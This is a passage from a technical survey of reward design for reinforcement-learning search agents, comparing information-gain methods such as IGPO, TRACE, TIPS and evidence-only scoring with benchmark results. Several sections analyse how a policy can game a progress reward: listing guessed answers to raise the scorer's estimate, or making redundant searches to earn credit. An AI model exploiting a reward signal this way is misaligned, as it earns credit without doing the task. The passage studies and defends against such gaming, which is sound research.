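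The training algorithm weakens this incentive by crediting each turn only with its own increase in belief, so a question that lowers belief gets no credit for a later recovery. Training therefore neither penalizes the fall nor directly reinforces it. The incentive is also limited because the agent can't choose the replies and the game ends after 20 questions. The decline in repeated questions suggests that the agents did not learn to exploit the cut-off in this way.

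Versions without the cut-off, which kept negative changes, trained noticeably worse. Auzina and colleagues attribute this to large negative updates that overwhelmed the outcome reward. A change in log-probability is unbounded, so one surprising reply can outweigh the outcome reward for the whole game. Liang and colleagues found a related problem in search agents, where full penalties for unhelpful documents taught the model to stop searching.

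Training worked best with a weight of λ = 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. The double rise in the example earns 0.46 instead of 0.23 at λ = 0.1, and 2.30 at λ = 0.5.

### Scoring with a frozen copy

IGPO and ΔBelief-RL use the current policy to score its own progress, so the measure changes as the policy learns. A model that became less certain before its first search would have more room for later gains. IGPO treats each gain as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient, which prevents training from directly increasing the gains by lowering that initial certainty. But the estimates still change from one update to the next for reasons unrelated to search quality.

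Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, keep the scorer fixed by using a frozen copy of the starting policy. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability per token that this copy gives the reference answer after k tool calls. TRACE defines the remaining gap as d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small constant, and sets the value of the state to

V_k = log(d_0 / d_k).

A tool call then receives a reward of log(d_k / d_{k+1}), which is larger when the call closes a larger fraction of the gap. With ε = 0.1, the setting used in training, reducing −ℓ from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a reward of 0.41, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02, although the raw gain is the same.

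These one-step credits telescope to log(d_0 / d_T), where T is the number of tool calls. Two searches that together close the gap by some amount earn no more than one search that closes it by the same amount, and a call that adds nothing earns nothing. Losing evidence and finding it again produces no extra reward, unlike in ΔBelief-RL.

But the sum is usually not zero, because the agent keeps the final value when it answers. An agent that collects useful evidence and then answers wrongly still receives the bonus. The one-step credits prevent padding from increasing the total, but they don't meet the end condition that would keep the best policy unchanged. Tao and colleagues add the normalised outcome reward to keep training aimed at correct answers.

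One-step credit also misses delayed effects. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes likely after the agent opens one. TRACE therefore credits each call with a weighted average of the changes over K calls, starting with that one. Tao and colleagues used K = 3 and a discount of 0.8, so the weights in a full window are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. Calls near the end of the attempt also get extra credit based on the outcome.

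With this average, the rewards no longer telescope exactly, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows an attempt with three calls, only one of which changes the value, by 1. It omits the extra credit for the outcome.

| Useful call | Credit for call 1 | Credit for call 2 | Credit for call 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.88 |
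| Third | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

The totals differ because the window is shorter near the end, which gives each remaining change more weight. A call also earns credit if a useful one follows soon after. This is intended when the first call found the link that the second one opened, but the formula gives the same credit when the first call was useless and unrelated to the second.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where it raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. GRPO with the outcome reward alone reached 30.0 and 36.4, so the progress bonus accounts for only about six points of each gain. Averaged over this and three open-web benchmarks, the bonus added 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger one.

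Further tests on the smaller model support the choice of estimate, though each used only one training run. Using plain changes in log-probability gave a score of 32.4, compared with 35.5 for the log-ratio version. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below outcome-only training, and a very high weight on the bonus lowered it to 31.1. Replacing the frozen starting model with a checkpoint from update 200 gave 36.1, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular scorer.

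### What the policy can still influence

Freezing the scorer prevents the policy from changing its weights, but the policy can still change the scorer's input. The transcript includes the agent's own guesses and queries, which can make the reference answer more likely even if the documents contain nothing new. For example, an agent might raise the probability of the right name by listing many possible names, without finding any evidence for it.

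*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) prevents this by giving the scorer only the question and the retrieved documents. A search can change the estimate only by adding documents, so the agent gains nothing by guessing or by rewording a query that returns the same pages. The method restored useful credit in more than 97% of groups in which every attempt failed. But it doesn't credit good reasoning about documents the agent already has, so the agent must still learn that from the outcome reward.

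Liang and colleagues had a similar reason for comparing retrieved documents with random ones instead of comparing the whole transcript before and after a turn. The turn-to-turn change mixes the effects of the reasoning, the query and the documents. Their method keeps the context before the documents the same in both cases, so a guess in the agent's earlier reasoning doesn't count as a gain from the search.

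In *TIPS*, Xie and colleagues use a teacher model to measure the probability of the correct answer and add the change in that probability to the reward as potential-based shaping. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report exact-match and F1 scores 11.8% and 13.6% higher than with PPO. *TIPS* describes the guidance as policy-invariant, but that property requires the potential to return to zero when the agent answers and the algorithm to count all the later shaping rewards, even when the teacher is a separate model.

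The table compares what each method needs and how the policy can affect its estimate.

| Method | Who computes the estimate | How the policy can influence it | What the reference answer is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process advantage verifiers | A separately trained network, kept fixed | Through the text it writes | Labelling the network's training data |
| Meta reinforcement fine-tuning | The same model, made to answer early | By changing how often early answers are right | Checking those answers |
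| IGPO | The current policy | Through its text and its changing weights | Measuring the answer's probability |
| ΔBelief-RL | The current policy | Through its questions and its changing weights | Measuring the answer's probability |
| TRACE | A frozen copy of the starting policy | Through its actions and the documents it finds | Measuring the answer's probability |
| TIPS | A teacher model | Through its reasoning and tool calls | Measuring the answer's probability |
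| Evidence-only scoring | A model given only the question and documents | By finding different documents | Measuring the answer's probability |

A forced answer earns credit only when it is right, so it is harder to exploit than the probability of a reference answer, but it takes more compute to measure. The probability works best when the reference answer is short and unique. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding the probability of a single solution may reduce variety when several solutions are acceptable.

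Other methods estimate progress from the agent's own behaviour. *InfoPO* rewards turns in which the user's feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. This suits vague requests that the agent has to clarify, but it can also reward turns in which misleading feedback changes the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups the model's answers by meaning and calculates an information gain from their distribution. The reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which limits the benefit of becoming confident in a wrong one.

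### Search agents under equal conditions

Papers on search agents often use different documents, models and tool formats, so their reported gains are hard to compare. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four training methods in the same software with the same 9,000 questions. The methods were outcome-only training; IGPO; GiGPO, which compares steps taken from similar states in different attempts; and Tree-GRPO, which branches attempts from a shared beginning. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on five question sets.

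| Model and tool format | Outcome only | IGPO | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% | 47.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% | 44.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5% | 29.7% | 43.5% | 40.5% |

Outcome-only training was best in three of the five settings. IGPO beat it in only one, by half a point, and scored far lower in two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to measure progress, because this model was worse at following instructions and using information in its context. After IGPO training, it searched only once per question.

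With Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, IGPO had the opposite effect on search. The agent averaged 2.99 searches per question out of a maximum of four, compared with 1.72 after outcome-only training, but was no more accurate. On a separate set of questions, 40% of the documents it retrieved overlapped with earlier results, compared with 4% for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the information-gain reward on every step, which dominates the update when the answer is wrong. Normalisation may also contribute, because a redundant search should add no information but can still receive positive credit if the average gain is negative.

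The comparison also revealed that the standard Wikipedia collection lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. In outcome-only training, agents answered about half of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory, so the outcome reward reinforced searches that could not have found the full evidence. Adding the missing documents improved accuracy by two to six points, more than the differences between training methods.

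When Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions instead, IGPO scored highest, averaging 46.8% or 47.9% depending on the training document collection, compared with 45.8% or 46.1% for the outcome reward alone. The ranking therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and the evidence doesn't show that information-gain rewards are generally better or worse.

These results also come from fairly short tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that nearly all the questions can be answered within eight searches, and their main comparison allowed four. TRACE trained agents with up to 60 tool calls, so a single outcome reward had to serve as feedback on many more decisions. A progress bonus may be more useful on longer tasks like these, although IGPO, GiGPO and outcome-only training all lost about five points when Zhao and colleagues raised the limit to 32 calls.

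### Using the estimate to choose what to sample

An estimate of progress can also guide where the software samples new attempts. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of partial searches and continues the more promising ones more often, measuring promise by the probability of the reference answer and its latest increase. In IGPO training, successful attempts had much larger total gains than failed ones, which supports using this measure.

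The reward for a completed attempt depends on whether its answer is correct. The estimate still affects the objective, because the sampled attempts no longer represent what the policy would normally do. Zhang and colleagues intend this effect, and their method treats the favoured attempts as examples from a better teacher. It also uses accumulated information gain as the reward for a path that ends without an answer. Average accuracy was 2.9% higher than that of the strongest competing method for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one.

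*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) looks for a turn that sharply lowered the probability of the reference answer, returns to the point before it and tries several alternatives. It is more likely to continue the alternatives that raise this probability. When it averages the outcomes to assign credit, it gives those alternatives less weight to try to undo this preference.

For example, if one alternative is three times as likely to be chosen as another, its outcome gets a third as much weight. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that suitable weights recover the policy's true average in an idealised case. In practice, the method uses approximate scores and normalises the weights over a small tree, so it only approximates this result. Across seven question sets and three models, it had the highest overall exact-match accuracy of the methods compared.

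Here a bad estimate mostly wastes samples rather than rewarding the wrong behaviour. The search may also find a correct solution that ordinary sampling would miss, and the outcome reward can then reinforce it. If every branch still fails, the policy learns nothing from the problem.
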